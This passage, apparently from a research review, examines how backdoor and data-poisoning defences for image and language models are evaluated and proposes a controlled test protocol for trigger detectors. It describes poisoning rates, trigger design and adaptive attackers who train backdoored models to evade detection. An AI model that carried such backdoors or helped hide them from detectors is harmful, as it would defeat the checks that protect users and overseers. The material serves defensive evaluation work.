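Spectral signatures and compatibility clustering filter the training examples, while NAD and AIBD work on a finished model. AIBD had the lowest attack success rate of the four, but its networks were useless because they classified only 2.8% of clean images correctly, when guessing would get 1% right.

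The two filters kept more of the accuracy but left the backdoor working, which Abad and colleagues attribute to the poisoned examples that remained. An attack with less poison is usually weaker even without a defence, so the lower attack success at 0.5% doesn't show that the filters work better when there is less poison. Showing what the filters contributed would require comparing these figures with the attack success rate without a defence.

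Badly damaging a model can also make its backdoor seem stronger. Hughes and colleagues tried to remove backdoors by pruning, or deleting parts of the model. When they pruned half of the attention heads or layers, the negative-tone backdoor's success rate fell from 46% to about 26%, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 58% to about 44%. When they pruned 90%, the test score dropped to chance, but attack success rose to between 61% and 81%. The researchers interpreted this as the backdoor persisting and sometimes growing stronger. To support that interpretation, they would need the pruned model's rate of negative outputs without the trigger, because a broken model might produce text that the judge marks as negative whatever the prompt.

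A single retraining run isn't enough to judge a defence. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, with a patch trigger and 0.5% poison. Clean accuracy hardly changed from run to run for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half.

### What 183 papers tested

Abad and colleagues ran their experiments as part of a November 2025 review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences. The review covered 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, all but two of them from nine leading AI and security conferences.

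Over 73% of the defences used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, which contain small, simple images. Abad and colleagues write at one point that 73% used only these datasets, but they also found that most defences used three datasets, so the weaker claim is more likely to be right. Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs. Images were the most common kind of data throughout, although text has received more attention since 2022.

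The attacks researchers used were mostly old and easy to see. The two most common date from 2017, and the newest of the five most common is from 2021. Researchers seldom used clean-label attacks or triggers designed to be hard to notice, and only nine papers measured how noticeable an attack was.

The papers most often used poison rates of 1% and 5%. About 5% of them used rates as low as 0.5%, which is still 200 times the rate in the example with 250 poisoned documents among 10 million. Many papers did not report how well the attack worked without a defence.

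About 58% of the defences were tested against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and tries to get around it. The share was about 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. Abad and colleagues say that researchers almost never run such tests, which is hard to reconcile with their own count. The count may overstate adaptive testing, because a single weak attempt to evade a defence would be enough to include it.

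Reporting was also incomplete. About 65% of the papers from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences gave attack success rates, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, gave clean accuracy. About 5% reported running time. Most papers didn't discuss how the defence affects a clean model, although a defender who scans many datasets will apply it mainly to clean datasets.

To find out how much these choices matter, Abad and colleagues ran over 3,000 experiments. They tested 15 defences (16 according to the abstract) against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with poison rates from 0.5% to 20% and with no poison. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing.

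The ranking of the defences changed from one dataset to another. Metasift, which picks out a clean part of the training data, did badly on CIFAR-100, with clean accuracy of about 12%. On ImageNet-1K, it was the only defence that worked, with attack success of at most 1% and clean accuracy between 66% and 80%. NAD was among the best on the two smaller datasets but ruined the networks on ImageNet-1K. Some defences did a lot of harm even on unpoisoned data. On unpoisoned CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was 82% with one defence and below 30% with three others.

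Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings. They argue that this is the only fair choice, but concede that it probably made several defences look worse than they are. A defence carefully tuned for a dataset could do better, if the tuning doesn't require knowing the trigger. The experiments also covered only images, so the figures don't apply to searches for repeated phrases. The gaps in testing also exist for text, since most of the text methods described earlier were tested at poison rates of at least 1% and against attackers who didn't know the method.

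### A test protocol for shared triggers

A good test would change one property of the trigger at a time, so that a drop in performance has a clear cause. The base case here is a pool of 2,500 texts, 250 of which contain a five-word trigger:

| Property | Base case | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 50%, 1%, 0.1% |
| Completeness | All five words in every copy | Four words, three words, one word replaced |
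| Placement | Together, at a random position | At the start, at the end, scattered through the text |
| Commonness | Each word in 1 of 100,000 ordinary texts | 1 of 1,000, 1 of 10 |

The tester should lower prevalence by adding clean texts while keeping all 250 poisoned ones. Removing poisoned texts would also weaken the backdoor, so a miss could be due to either the lower prevalence or the weaker backdoor. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the pool would have 250,000 texts, and running the method on it would also show whether the method is fast enough to use.

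Varying the trigger's position matters because an easy position can make a method look better than it is. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger at the start of the prompt in every model they poisoned, which probably made it easier to leak. Tests also need common words as triggers, because attackers can use them. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) made "cool" a trigger in a model that generates both images and text.

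Changing one property at a time requires 12 settings, compared with 192 for testing every combination. With ten randomly generated pools per setting, that is 120 runs instead of 1,920. The most important combination to add is low prevalence with incomplete copies, because both leave fewer matching pieces for the search to count. A method that handles either one alone may still fail when they occur together.

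If the test includes a trained model, the tester should also vary how intensively it was trained. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found that detectors did significantly worse when the attacker trained the model on the poisoned data either more or less intensively than usual. A tester who uses only the standard settings will therefore overestimate a detector. For every model, the tester should publish the attack success rate with the full trigger and the rate of the target behaviour without it.

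The clean data should be of three kinds. Matched pools, identical to the poisoned ones except for the poison, show whether the detector responds to the poison. Ordinary collections from several sources show whether it wrongly flags the licence notices, idioms and contributors' sign-offs that defenders will meet in practice. The third kind contains a harmless phrase that the tester plants exactly as often as the trigger but pairs with normal answers. A detector that flags this phrase as readily as the trigger is only detecting repeated text. Showing with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 5% takes at least 59 clean pools of the same kind, with none flagged. A tester who has only a dozen pools and sees no false positives should therefore also report the upper bound on the rate.

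Testers need to fix their thresholds before the test, including the support threshold, the number of candidates to keep, the cut-off for calling a model backdoored and the rule for what counts as recovering the trigger. They can adjust these on one set of attacks, then use different triggers and target behaviours for the final test. Fixing the main threshold isn't always enough. Liu and Zhang set theirs in advance, but their score also depends on how many top tokens it compares, and they report that their default of five gave the best results on the same kind of model. For the trigger "pass=9071" on other image models, they had to raise that number to 1,000 to restore full detection.

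Testers should then have an attacker who knows these settings try to evade the detector, and check that the backdoor still works. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to behave like the original on ordinary inputs, to hide the changes that some detectors look for. The negative-tone backdoor survived this training in most of the smaller models, but the success rate of backdoors against refusal fell from about 39% to 9%, so failing to detect those weakened backdoors would matter little.

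Finally, the tester should report where each failure happened. For the fixed-output models, the results of Microsoft's scanner break down like this:

| Stage | Models left | Share that passed this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models at the start | 41 | |
| Motif discovery kept a string that works | 39 | 95% |
| A string that works was in the top ten | 36 | 92% |
| The similarity test flagged the model | 36 | 100% |

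The final test never failed when given a working string, so improving it wouldn't have caught any of the five missed models. A better ranking could have caught three. The other two were lost at motif discovery. Recording how often the trigger appears in each model's leaked text would show whether the search dropped the trigger or the model rarely leaked it.
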